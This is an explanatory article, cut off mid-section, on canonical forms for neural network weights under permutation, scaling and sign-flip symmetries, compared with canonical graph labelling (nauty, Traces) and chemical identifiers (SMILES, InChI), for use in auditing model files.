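# Canonical forms for neural networks and their use in auditing

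## Why one network has many weight files

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets their values, and a weight file stores the values in some order. A great many different files give networks that compute exactly the same outputs from the same inputs. For most purposes people still treat the file as the network when they publish it, hash it, or subtract one file from another to see what changed, and this can mislead them. A canonical form is a rule that picks one standard file from each family of equivalent files. Canonical forms interest auditors, who inspect a trained model to learn where it came from or whether anyone has altered it, because comparing raw files mixes differences that affect the network's outputs with differences that don't.

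In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, numbers pass through a sequence of layers of units (also called neurons). A unit multiplies each of its inputs by an incoming weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to the sum. Its outgoing weights multiply the result on the way to the next layer. The activations used below are ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), and tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

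Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and no biases:

f(x, y) = 2·relu(3x + 4y) + 5·relu(x)

We can list the two units in the opposite order without changing their sum. We can then divide the incoming weights of the 3x + 4y unit by 5, giving (0.6, 0.8), and multiply its outgoing weight by 5, giving 10. The two factors cancel because relu(z/5) = relu(z)/5.

| | Unit 1, incoming | Unit 1, outgoing | Unit 2, incoming | Unit 2, outgoing |
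|---|---|---|---|---|
| First file | (3, 4) | 2 | (1, 0) | 5 |
| Second file | (1, 0) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 |

The two files differ in all six positions but give the same output at every point. At (1, 1), for example, the first gives 2·7 + 5·1 = 19 and the second gives 5·1 + 10·1.4 = 19. Yet if each file is treated as a list of six numbers, the straight-line distance from the first file to the second is about 7.40, barely less than the distance of about 7.42 from the first file to a file of zeros.

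### Permutation, scaling and sign flips

Both changes are symmetries: changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of the subject, write them in one formula. Let W₁ hold the incoming weights, one row per unit, and W₂ the outgoing weights, one column per unit, so that the network computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the activation. Replace W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹, for some invertible matrix g. The function stays the same whenever σ(gz) = gσ(z), because g then passes through the activation and meets its inverse on the other side. (Biases change along with the rows of W₁.)

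The activation determines which matrices pass through. A permutation matrix, which only reorders the units, passes through any activation that applies the same function to every unit. A diagonal matrix of positive numbers passes through ReLU, and this is called positive scaling. Negative factors do not pass through, since relu(−z) is not −relu(z). Tanh permits no rescaling, because doubling z does not double tanh(z), but a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s does pass through it. This is called the sign flip, and it means that negating a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the output unchanged.

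A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ for a layer of 128 units (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*). The numbers of orderings for separate layers multiply, except where a network adds an earlier layer's output to a later one's, because those two layers must keep the same order. Each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, has 3,072 units (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026, *Interfaces and Modules*), and its number of orderings has more than 9,000 digits.

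In a tanh layer, each unit can also flip sign independently, so there are 2ⁿ·n! equivalent files. In a ReLU layer there are infinitely many, because each unit can be rescaled by any positive number. This makes one degree of freedom per unit redundant. The example stores six numbers, but only four independent combinations of them affect f. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves the general result for fully connected ReLU networks whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two: the dimension of the set of functions equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

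### Classes, invariants, canonical forms and alignment

Given a set of symmetries, two weight settings belong to the same equivalence class if those symmetries can turn one into the other. Under permutation and positive scaling, the example's class contains every file in which one unit has incoming weights (3s, 4s) and outgoing weight 2/s, and the other has incoming weights (t, 0) and outgoing weight 5/t. Here s and t are any positive numbers, and the units can be in either order.

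An invariant is a quantity that is the same for every member of a class. One example uses the product of each unit's outgoing weight and the length of its incoming weight vector. These products are 5·2 = 10 and 1·5 = 5 in the first file, and 5 and 10 in the second, so the unordered pair {5, 10} is an invariant. If two files have different pairs, they cannot belong to the same class. A matching pair doesn't prove that they do, because 10·relu(y) + 5·relu(x) also has the pair {5, 10} but is a different function.

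A canonical form is one member of the class, computed by a fixed rule that gives the same result for every member of a class and different results for different classes. Sorting the example's units by outgoing weight fails the first requirement, because rescaling a unit changes its outgoing weight and sorting does not undo that change. Reducing each file to its pair of products fails the second. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) proves a slightly different pair of properties for a canonical form of one-hidden-layer tanh networks: the result computes the same function as the input file, and any two files with the same function give the same result. The first of these properties ensures that files with different functions give different results, since one result cannot compute two functions.

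Alignment finds the symmetry that brings one network's weights closest to those of a second network, the reference model. In the example, aligning the second file to the first undoes the swap and the rescaling and returns the first file exactly. Aligning it to a different reference model could return something else. The two networks do not have to compute the same function, and in practice they almost never do.

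### How far the function determines the weights

If two files have the same canonical form, they compute the same function, because every step used to reach that form was a symmetry. Different canonical forms show only that the chosen symmetries do not connect the two files, which may still compute the same function if the list of symmetries is incomplete. Kozyra and Bronstein note of their own list for transformers that proving each listed change preserves the function does not prove the list is complete. Theorems about completeness are called identifiability theorems.

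The oldest of these results is Héctor Sussmann's, from 1992, for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is irreducible if it has no redundant units, meaning that every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias, even after a sign flip. Sussmann proved that two irreducible networks compute the same function only if they have the same number of hidden units and one can be turned into the other by permuting units and flipping signs. The equivalence class of an irreducible network with n hidden units therefore has exactly 2ⁿ·n! members, and comparing their canonical forms under those two symmetries is enough to tell whether two irreducible networks compute the same function.

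Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) give a new proof in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, and two of their results are relevant to comparing models. First, agreement on any small open region of inputs is enough, because tanh is analytic and two such networks that agree on a region must agree everywhere. Second, if the functions of a sequence of networks approach that of an irreducible network of the same width, then the weights also approach that network's weights, up to permutation and sign flips. The second result gives no rate of convergence, so it does not establish how close the weights must be when the outputs agree to three decimal places.

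Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, studied tanh networks with more layers. They considered transformations of the whole weight space that preserve the network's function at every setting of the weights. They proved that every such transformation that is analytic (expressible as a power series) is a composition of permutations and sign flips. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu explain in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* that the word "analytic" excludes changes that work only at particular weights. The theorem therefore leaves open whether two particular files could be equivalent for some other reason. Chen and colleagues also described a wedge-shaped region that is a tiny fraction of weight space but just large enough to hold a copy of every network. Choosing the copy inside the wedge gives a canonical form.

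Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, state that, "aside from technicalities", complete knowledge of a deep tanh network's output determines its architecture, weights and biases. These technicalities are substantial, since the theorem requires full connections between layers and nonzero biases, as Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) point out in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*. It therefore does not cover pruned networks.

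Deng and colleagues prove a close counterpart for ReLU networks to the 1993 theorem of Chen and colleagues. They show that permutation and positive scaling account for every sufficiently regular transformation of the weights that preserves the function across the whole weight space. Their proof also covers convolutional and residual networks. For individual files with one hidden layer, Petzka and colleagues give conditions that we can check by hand on the example. The two units switch on at different lines, 3x + 4y = 0 and x = 0, and no selection of the weighted terms 6x + 8y and 5x adds up to a constant. So any other file that computes f, meets the same conditions and has no removable unit must come from the first file by reordering and positive scaling.

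The guarantee weakens with more hidden layers. The title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper is easy to over-read, because the result is that most *architectures* admit identifiable weights, in the sense that some open region of weight space has no further equivalences. They also construct another open region where no unit is removable and yet each function has a continuous family of extra weight settings. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) constructs networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking layer by layer would miss the problem. It also gives a polynomial-time test of whether two weight files represent the same function, for typical weights in one family of networks with two hidden layers.

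### Equivalences that hold only at particular weights

Sussmann's conditions exclude networks with redundant units, and it is easy to see why. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, the unit is dead and its incoming weights can take any value at all. If a unit's incoming weights are all zero, it outputs a constant, which the next layer's bias can absorb. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, outgoing weight can move freely from one to the other. Suppose a third unit joins the example:

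f(x, y) = a·relu(3x + 4y) + (2 − a)·relu(3x + 4y) + 5·relu(x)

Every value of a gives the same function. But no permutation or scaling turns the weights at a = 1 into the weights at a = 1.5, because both operations preserve the products of length and outgoing weight, which are {5, 5, 5} at a = 1 and {7.5, 2.5, 5} at a = 1.5. A canonical form that accounts only for permutation and scaling would therefore give different results for two files that compute the same function.

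Units can also cancel in larger groups without any two being copies. Petzka and colleagues give an example of six ReLU units whose outputs sum to zero for every input. The first pair, relu(x) − relu(−x), equals x, a second pair makes y, and a third pair subtracts x + y. Adding this group, scaled by any constant, to a network does not change the network's function.

All of these require exact coincidences among the weights, which have probability zero if the weights are random. But Farrugia-Roberts argues that training does not choose weights at random and may well favour solutions with redundant units, and a network that comes near such a coincidence has many near-equivalents. Someone can also create a coincidence deliberately to disguise a file, for instance by turning a dead unit into a second copy of a live one. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the remedy is to remove redundant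 units before choosing the representative, as Farrugia-Roberts does.

Deep ReLU networks can have a further kind of equivalence that needs no coincidence in the weights and survives small changes to them. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only nonnegative inputs. If its incoming weights are all positive and its bias is not negative, it is always on, so ReLU leaves its output unchanged. If two such units output p and q, they can be replaced by units that output 2p + q and p + q, since the next layer can recover p as the first minus the second and q as twice the second minus the first. Petzka and colleagues trained a simple network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that about half of each unit's incoming weights were negative, which makes this arrangement unlikely in practice. They add that a unit can stay permanently on for more complicated reasons. Zhao and colleagues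 summarise experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, which found hidden equivalences of this general sort to be rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

### What an auditor wants from a standard form

The simplest use of canonical forms is to check whether two files encode the same network. The raw example files have different hashes, but their canonical forms have the same hash. Auditors also want a small edit to a model to produce a small change in its canonical form, a property the statistician Cosma Shalizi asks for in the notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023). Sorting doesn't guarantee this, because if two units have sorting keys of 1.000 and 1.001, a tiny edit can reverse their order and change every entry in both rows. Finally, auditors want stable names for parts, so that "unit 37" refers to the same unit from one report to the next. Shalizi doubts that single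 units should have names at all if equivalent networks can mix them freely. Sussmann's theorem rules out such mixing for irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer, because every equivalent file of the same width contains the same units up to order and sign. Mixing is still possible in the permanently active ReLU pair and in the attention layers of transformers, whose symmetries include mixing by arbitrary invertible matrices.

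## How graphs and molecules are given canonical labels

Mathematicians and chemists dealt with equivalent files decades before anyone needed to compare trained networks. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Storing a graph requires numbering its vertices, and there are n! ways to number n vertices. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices turns one into the other. Renumbering is the symmetry here, and a graph's equivalence class contains every graph isomorphic to it. A molecule is a graph with atoms for vertices and bonds for edges, so a chemical database can also store the same molecule under many different numberings.

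Canonical forms are useful when there are many graphs to compare. McKay (2012), in *Graph Isomorphism*, gives the examples of looking up a graph in a database and removing duplicates from a large collection. Finding the duplicates among a million graphs by testing every pair takes about 500 billion tests. Canonical forms reduce this to computing a million forms and sorting them.

Such a form is easy to define. For each numbering of the vertices, we go through the pairs in a fixed order, writing 1 for each pair with an edge and 0 for each pair without. The canonical form uses the numbering that gives the largest string of digits. Hartke and Radcliffe explain in *McKay's Canonical Graph Labeling Algorithm* that finding this numbering typically requires checking essentially all possible numberings, and a graph with 20 vertices has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Practical programs use a different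 rule that is harder to state but much faster to compute.

### Colour refinement

Most of the work is sorting vertices by their surroundings. The procedure starts by giving every vertex the same colour. It then picks one colour as the reference and counts how many neighbours of that colour each vertex has. If vertices of the same colour have different counts, it splits them into new colours, with the lower counts first. It repeats this with other reference colours until no more splits occur. The colouring is then equitable, meaning that any two vertices of the same colour have the same number of neighbours of each colour. Because the procedure uses only counts and not vertex numbers, renumbering the input doesn't change which vertices end up together or the order of the colours.

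Hartke and Radcliffe work through the example of a three-by-three grid of vertices. The four corners have two neighbours each, the four vertices halfway along the sides have three, and the centre has four, so colouring the vertices by their number of neighbours produces three colours. Further rounds of counting don't split these colours, because every corner has two side vertices as neighbours, and every side vertex has two corners and the centre.

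If refinement gives every vertex its own colour, the order of the colours is a canonical numbering and no further step is needed. Refinement does not achieve this for the grid, and for some graphs it does not even split the initial colour. For example, a six-cycle (six vertices in a ring) and a graph made of two separate triangles both have six vertices, each with two neighbours. A single colour is already equitable in both, so refinement cannot distinguish them.

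Counting the triangles at each vertex would distinguish these two graphs, because every vertex of the second graph lies in a triangle and no vertex of the six-cycle does. McKay and Piperno (2013), in *Practical graph isomorphism, II*, mention triangle counts as a simple way to strengthen refinement, though computing them takes extra time. But no information about the graph's structure can distinguish one vertex of the six-cycle from another, because rotating the cycle can move any vertex to the position of any other.

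### Fixing a vertex and branching

The solution is to break the symmetry artificially by giving one vertex a colour of its own, a step called individualization, and then refining again. The table shows this for a six-cycle numbered 1 to 6 around the ring and for two triangles, one on vertices 1, 2, 3 and the other on 4, 5, 6. Each pair of curly brackets holds the vertices of one colour.

| Step | Six-cycle | Two triangles |
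|---|---|---|
| Refine | {1,2,3,4,5,6} | {1,2,3,4,5,6} |
| Fix vertex 1, refine | {1} {3,5} {4} {2,6} | {1} {4,5,6} {2,3} |
| Fix a vertex in the first colour that still has several, refine | {1} {3} {5} {4} {6} {2} | {1} {4} {5,6} {2,3} |
| Repeat until every colour has one vertex | (already done) | {1} {4} {5} {6} {2} {3} |
| Edges after renumbering the vertices in this order | 1–5, 1–6, 2–4, 2–6, 3–4, 3–5 | 1–5, 1–6, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4, 5–6 |

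Once one vertex is fixed, the colours contain 1, 2, 1 and 2 vertices in the six-cycle, but 1, 3 and 2 in the two triangles. Each graph gives the same sizes whichever vertex is fixed, so no renumbering can turn one graph into the other.

Fixing vertex 1 was an arbitrary choice, but a canonical form can't depend on arbitrary choices. The algorithm therefore tries every vertex of the chosen colour, and does so again each time refinement stops with some vertices still sharing a colour. These attempts form a search tree. Its root is the first refined colouring, each branch fixes a different vertex, and each leaf is a colouring in which every vertex has its own colour. Each leaf's colours number the vertices, which gives a renumbered graph. The canonical form is the greatest of these graphs under a fixed ordering, such as the comparison of digit strings described earlier.

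Hartke and Radcliffe prove that this method works. Renumbering the input changes every node of the tree in the same way, so the leaves still produce the same set of renumbered graphs, with the same greatest member.

The tree for the six-cycle has 6 × 2 = 12 leaves, and all of them produce the edge list in the table. The tree for the two triangles has 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 leaves, which also share a single edge list. In other graphs, different leaves can produce different edge lists. One example is the 12-vertex graph made up of the six-cycle and the two triangles together. Refinement gives all 12 vertices the same colour, but fixing a vertex of the six-cycle leads to a different renumbered graph than fixing a vertex of a triangle. A program that fixed whichever vertex came first in the file would therefore give different answers for different files of the same graph.

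### Cutting the tree down: nauty and Traces

The full tree is often too large to search. It has at least as many leaves as the graph has automorphisms, which are renumberings that leave the edge list unchanged. A highly symmetric graph can have a very large number of these. Programs prune the tree in two main ways.

One way to prune the search tree is to compute a summary at each node that does not depend on the vertex numbers, such as the number of vertices of each colour, listed in the order the colours appeared. If two nodes at the same depth have different summaries, the program keeps the one with the greater summary and discards the other along with everything below it. In the 12-vertex example, ring vertices and triangle vertices have different summaries after a single step, so the program immediately discards the branches for one of the two kinds.

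The other kind of pruning uses automorphisms. When two leaves produce the same renumbered graph, comparing their numberings reveals an automorphism. That automorphism maps some unexplored branches onto explored ones, so they cannot produce a new renumbered graph. The three-by-three grid has eight leaves, one for each rotation or reflection of the square, but Hartke and Radcliffe's pruned search visits only three. Those three reveal one reflection and one rotation, which together generate all eight automorphisms.

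Parris and Read introduced the general approach in 1969, and Brendan McKay's program nauty made it practical at the end of the 1970s. Nauty could handle very regular graphs with hundreds of vertices and graphs with many automorphisms. McKay and Piperno credit this mainly to its use of automorphisms to prune the search tree. The program searches the tree depth-first, comparing each new leaf with the first one and with the best so far.

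Adolfo Piperno's program Traces searches in a different order. *Search Space Contraction in Canonical Labeling of Graphs* (Piperno, 2008) describes its original design. Traces works through the tree one level at a time and keeps only the nodes with the greatest summary on each level, so it never explores deep into a branch that a better node elsewhere would have ruled out. Traces finds automorphisms by comparing leaves, which a search by levels reaches last, so it also follows one random path from each node straight down to a leaf. It compares summaries while it is still computing them, and can abandon a refinement before finishing it. In McKay and Piperno's 2013 benchmarks, nauty was generally faster on small graphs and some easy families, and Traces was faster on most of the difficult ones.

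According to the *nauty and Traces User's Guide* (McKay and Piperno, 2025), the canonical form these programs produce depends on the program, its mode, several of its options and its version. Versions 2.4 to 2.9 of nauty produce the same form, and the compiler, operating system and hardware make no difference unless the compiler is very old or broken. Two people who want to compare canonical forms therefore have to agree on settings first.

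### How hard the problem is

No known algorithm tests any two graphs for isomorphism in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the number of vertices. Nobody has shown that the problem is NP-complete either, which would make it as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Theorists doubt that it is, because a hierarchy of complexity classes that they expect to be distinct would then collapse.

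László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow proved in 1980 that a simple method gives canonical labels to almost all graphs. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each pair of n vertices has an edge. When n is large, the roughly 3 log₂ n vertices with the most neighbours almost always have different numbers of neighbours, so the method can order them by that number. Each remaining vertex almost always has its own pattern of edges to those vertices, and sorting the patterns orders the rest. The share of graphs on which the method fails shrinks to zero as n grows.

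Real programs behave similarly. McKay wrote in 2012 that the leading programs all take exponential time on their worst inputs, but these inputs are rather hard to find and most users never encounter them. The programs could handle the easiest graphs with tens of millions of vertices, but had trouble with the most difficult ones at hundreds or thousands.

The hard cases are graphs that researchers built deliberately. Colour refinement has stronger versions, known as Weisfeiler–Leman refinement, which colour groups of k vertices instead of single vertices. Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman built pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that these methods can separate only if k grows in proportion to the number of vertices. Daniel Neuen and Pascal Schweitzer then proved that a broad class of individualization-and-refinement programs must take exponential time on some graphs. The class covers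 programs that use nothing stronger than Weisfeiler–Leman refinement with a fixed k to refine colours, choose which colour to branch on and summarize nodes.

Both results are about particular methods. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) point out in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* that a different method can give canonical labels to the graphs of Cai, Fürer and Immerman in linear time.

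Babai announced a quasipolynomial algorithm for isomorphism in 2015 and published one for canonical forms in 2019. Quasipolynomial time is e raised to some fixed power of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Harald Helfgott's exposition of the corrected algorithm gave the explicit bound exp(O((log n)³)) for isomorphism. In 2026 Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz improved this to exp(O((log n)²)), or equivalently n^O(log n).

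Their bound does not apply to computing canonical forms. The algorithm takes two graphs and returns one isomorphism between them, if there is one, together with a set of automorphisms that generate all the other isomorphisms. It does not select a representative, and Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz state that canonization is a separate task. An isomorphism test only needs to match two given graphs, while a canonical form has to be computed from one graph alone, through choices that would come out the same on any renumbered copy. Comparing canonical forms is enough to test isomorphism, but no general way is known to turn an isomorphism test into a method for computing canonical forms with a similar amount of computation. Aligning two networks differs from computing a canonical form for one network in much the same way.

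Babai and Eugene Luks showed in the 1980s that canonical forms can be computed in polynomial time if no vertex has more than some fixed number of neighbours. Molecules meet this condition because atoms form few bonds, so computing time is not the main difficulty in chemistry.

### Ranking the atoms of a molecule

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has the structure CH₃–CH₂–OH. Chemical software usually leaves most hydrogens implicit, because the other atoms and their bonds determine them. Ethanol is then a chain of two carbons and an oxygen.

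David Weininger's SMILES notation, which dates from 1986, writes a molecule as a line of text. You start at any atom, walk along the bonds, and put side branches in parentheses. For ethanol, starting from the end carbon gives CCO, starting from the oxygen gives OCC, and starting from the middle carbon gives C(O)C, all of which are valid. O'Boyle (2012) notes in *Towards a Universal SMILES representation* that C-C-O, with the single bonds written out, is also valid. To get the same string every time, software needs a canonical order for the atoms.

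H. L. Morgan published the oldest widely used method in 1965 for the registry of compounds at Chemical Abstracts Service. Each atom starts with a value equal to its number of non-hydrogen neighbours. The algorithm then replaces every atom's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, and repeats this while the number of different values keeps rising. In pentane, a chain of five carbons, the values go from 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 to 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, so the middle carbon now has a value of its own. Numbering begins at the atom with the highest value and spreads outward through its neighbours, using element and bond type to break ties.

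Ethanol's end carbon, middle carbon and oxygen start with the values 1, 2 and 1. Another round would give 2, 2 and 2, which has fewer different values, so the algorithm keeps 1, 2 and 1. The middle carbon becomes atom 1. The end carbon and the oxygen are tied, so the algorithm orders them by element.

Morgan's method is close to colour refinement, but it sums the neighbours' values where colour refinement counts each value separately. Summing loses information, since an atom whose neighbours have values 1 and 3 gets the same total as an atom whose neighbours both have 2. Schneider, Sayle and Landrum (2015), in *Get Your Atoms in Order*, report that known problems with the algorithm lead to orderings that are not canonical, and that it has trouble with large molecules such as proteins. They published an open-source replacement.

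CANGEN, the procedure for canonical SMILES that Weininger and colleagues published in 1989, fixed the problem with sums. It starts from more information about each atom, including its element, charge and attached hydrogens. It then assigns a prime number to each rank and multiplies the primes of each atom's neighbours. Because prime factorization is unique, two atoms get the same product only if their neighbours have the same ranks. In ethanol, the end carbon ranks lowest, so the walk begins there and produces CCO.

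When ties remain, CANGEN picks one of the lowest-ranked tied atoms, lowers its rank slightly, and refines again. This is individualization without branching. The choice of atom doesn't affect the result if the tied atoms are interchangeable, as the six carbons of a plain ring are. But if refinement has failed to distinguish atoms that differ, the result can depend on which came first in the input file.

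### InChI and its layers

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began the International Chemical Identifier (InChI) project in 2000 to provide a free standard with open code. *InChI, the IUPAC International Chemical Identifier* (Heller, McNaught and colleagues, 2015) describes InChI's numbering procedure as almost the same as Weininger's until all ties are broken. InChI then repeats the tie-breaking for every possible sequence of choices and keeps the smallest resulting connection table. It uses McKay's algorithm to keep the number of choices from growing too large.

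Heller and colleagues illustrate refinement with 2-chlorobutane, CH₃–CH₂–CHCl–CH₃. The two end carbons start out tied because each has one bond to a non-hydrogen atom. One round of refinement separates them, because one is attached to a carbon with two such bonds and the other to a carbon with three.

Ethanol doesn't even need that round. Element and number of bonds already separate its three atoms, and the InChI is:

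InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3

In the standard InChI for ethanol, `InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3`, slashes separate the layers. The prefix gives the version of the standard, 1, and the letter S for "standard". The chemical formula comes next. The c layer lists the bonds between numbered atoms, here between atoms 1 and 2 and between atoms 2 and 3. Carbons are numbered before oxygen, so atom 3 is the oxygen. The h layer places one hydrogen on atom 3, two on atom 2 and three on atom 1. The inputs CCO, OCC and C(O)C all produce this same string.

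Further layers record charge, three-dimensional arrangement and isotopes where they apply. The software computes the numbering in stages, adding one kind of information at a time without changing earlier results. This lets chemists choose how finely to distinguish molecules. For example, two molecules that differ only in isotopes have the same string up to the isotope layer.

InChI strings can be very long, and search engines handle them badly, so there is also a 27-character version called the InChIKey. For ethanol it is LFQSCWFLJHTTHZ-UHFFFAOYSA-N. The first 14 letters encode 65 bits of a hash of the formula, connections and hydrogens. The next eight come from a 37-bit hash of most of the other layers. The remaining letters show whether the key is standard, which version produced it, and whether the software added or removed protons.

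Hashing removes the guarantee that different molecules have different labels. Heller and colleagues quote an estimate that a database of a billion compounds has a 1.3% chance of containing two different skeletons with the same first block. Users reported two collisions between 2007 and 2015, and a follow-up study found the rate consistent with theory. That is good enough for a catalogue, where collisions happen only by accident, but too weak for an audit, where someone might search for one. By the same estimate, a collection of about six billion skeletons should contain one collision, and ordinary computers can generate and hash that many. An auditor who hashes canonical forms should therefore not shorten the hash.

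### Where "canonical" depends on the software

The 1989 procedure for canonical SMILES left out stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. Two molecules with the same atoms and bonds can be mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, and a drug's effect may depend on which one it contains. O'Boyle recounts that Weininger's company sold a program that produced canonical SMILES but kept its algorithm secret, and that other developers wrote their own algorithms, all different and all unpublished. Open Babel's *Canonical Coding Algorithm*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source toolkit, still warns that canonical SMILES from one toolkit usually do not carry over to another.

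SMILES can represent benzene, a ring of six carbons, as C1=CC=CC=C1, with alternating single and double bonds, or as c1ccccc1, where lower-case letters mark the ring as aromatic (its electrons are spread evenly around it). Toolkits also use different rules to decide which more complicated rings are aromatic, so they can write different strings for the same molecule even if they number its atoms identically.

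O'Boyle proposed using the atom numbers from InChI, which has a single free implementation, to write SMILES. One version, Universal SMILES, keeps the molecule as the chemist drew it, while the other, Inchified SMILES, first converts the drawing to InChI's preferred structure.

To test Universal SMILES and Inchified SMILES, O'Boyle took about 1.14 million compounds from the ChEMBL database, scrambled each compound's atom order ten times, and checked whether all ten versions gave the same string. This is a planted relabelling, a control that applies a known random symmetry to see whether a method undoes it. Universal SMILES failed on 2,435 compounds (0.21%), Inchified SMILES on 141, and Open Babel's own canonical SMILES on 187. Many of the 187 failures came from a separate weakness in how Open Babel assigns alternating double bonds. Without those 187 compounds, Universal SMILES failed on 2,248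 and Inchified SMILES on none.

About 81% of the 2,248 failures arose because Open Babel and InChI differed on which atoms or double bonds have a meaningful arrangement in space. Others involved electric charge. InChI ignores the exact position of a charge that can move around a molecule, so it may treat two nitrogen atoms as interchangeable even when the drawing puts the charge on one of them. SMILES records the position, so the string depends on which nitrogen happened to get the lower number. InChI's numbering is canonical for the differences that InChI recognizes, but not for a format that records finer ones. The same mistake is easy to make with a network, for instance by sorting units with a rule that ignores their biases and then including the biases in the hash.

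### Deciding what counts as the same molecule

Some molecules switch back and forth between forms called tautomers, which differ in where a hydrogen atom sits and where the double bonds are. A bottle of the substance may contain several tautomers at once, which is a good reason to give them all one label. But a chemist who studies how a drug binds to a protein may care exactly where the hydrogen is, and would want separate labels. Whoever designs the labels has to decide which differences count, because graph theory doesn't determine this.

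Standard InChI gives the same label to all the tautomers of a molecule that it recognizes. It records which atoms share the mobile hydrogens, not which atom each hydrogen is attached to. Guanine, one of the four bases in DNA, has four hydrogens shared among six atoms. Chemists can distinguish the tautomers by adding a layer called FixedH, which records where the drawing placed each mobile hydrogen. This produces a non-standard InChI, whose prefix lacks the S that marks the standard form.

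The InChI software recognizes tautomers using a list of patterns. In the basic pattern that Heller and colleagues give, a hydrogen moves between atoms of nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur, selenium or tellurium. Carbon is not one of these elements, so acetaldehyde and vinyl alcohol, which differ by a hydrogen moving between carbon and oxygen, get different standard InChIs even though chemists also call them tautomers.

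Chemists draw the nitro group, a nitrogen with two oxygens, either with separated charges or with two double bonds, and InChI converts both drawings to the same form. It also breaks all bonds to metal atoms, because chemists draw those bonds in many different ways. Breaking them can give different substances the same label. O'Boyle found that Inchified SMILES gave copper oxide the same string as an entry listing copper and water as separate components.

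These choices affect a large share of records. Universal and Inchified SMILES differ mainly in whether they apply InChI's conversions, and the two strings were identical for only 52.5% of the ChEMBL compounds. Nitro groups accounted for many of the differences, and tautomers for most of the rest. Chemists sometimes dislike the results. For example, the conversion turns every amide, a very common group in drugs and proteins, into a rarer tautomer called an imidic acid.

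People who compare networks face similar decisions. For example, an auditor who wants to know what a model computes can remove dead units before choosing a representative, but one who wants to know whether someone has edited the model's file needs to keep them, because the edit might be in those units.

### What these forms rely on

Canonical labels for graphs and molecules work well because the data are discrete. An atom is carbon or oxygen, for example, and has two neighbours or three. Refinement therefore separates two atoms only when they really differ, and any tie it leaves is exact. Trained weights are noisy real numbers, so a tiny, meaningless difference can decide the order of two units.

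The final comparison is also exact, so a mismatch between two InChI strings doesn't show how different the molecules are. Atom numbers also don't carry over between similar molecules. The carbon attached to the oxygen is atom 2 in ethanol but atom 3 in 1-propanol, whose chain is one carbon longer. Chemists accept this because they use InChI to identify molecules and have other tools for measuring similarity. An auditor who wants "unit 37" to mean the same thing before and after fine-tuning needs a labeling method that, unlike InChI, keeps labels consistent between similar objects.

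A canonical form also depends on software that someone has to maintain. The InChI Trust's *IUPAC InChI moves to GitHub to support sustainable chemical standards development* reports that one expert, Igor Pletnev, maintained the InChI code until his death in 2021. The code then moved to an open project with more contributors. Its first release, version 1.07, came in July 2024 with many bug fixes. In *InChI 1.07 has been approved* (2024), the InChI Trust stresses that the developers tested it fully for compatibility with earlier versions. If an update changed the strings of existing molecules, new labels would no longer match those in databases. Updates can introduce errors even in mature programs. McKay and Piperno, in *nauty and Traces*, warn users that version 2.9.0 introduced a serious bug in dreadnaut, the package's interactive program.

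The first few characters of an InChI string show which version of the standard produced it and whether the standard options were used. A SMILES string shows neither, which is partly why "canonical SMILES" from two sources may not match for the same molecule. A hash of a network's canonical form would also lack this information, so anyone who publishes one should include the list of symmetries it accounts for and the exact version of the program that computed it.

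## Putting a feedforward network into canonical form

A feedforward network is easier to label than a graph because its inputs have a fixed order, with the same pixel or measurement first in every file, and its weights are real numbers, which seldom coincide. The usual procedure removes redundant units, fixes each unit's scale, fixes its sign if the activation allows sign flips, and then sorts the units in each layer. The various conventions for scale, sign and sorting all work in exact arithmetic, but they respond differently to small changes in the weights.

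### Removing redundant units

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm blanks each redundant unit by setting all its weights to zero. Before blanking a constant unit, the algorithm adds the unit's output to the output bias. Before blanking a copy, it adds the copy's outgoing weight to the other unit's, or subtracts it if the two units match only after a sign flip. The algorithm repeats these steps until no redundant units remain, because merging two units can create another redundant unit. For example, merging copies with outgoing weights 3 and −3 leaves a unit with an outgoing weight of zero.

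Here is a network with four hidden units:

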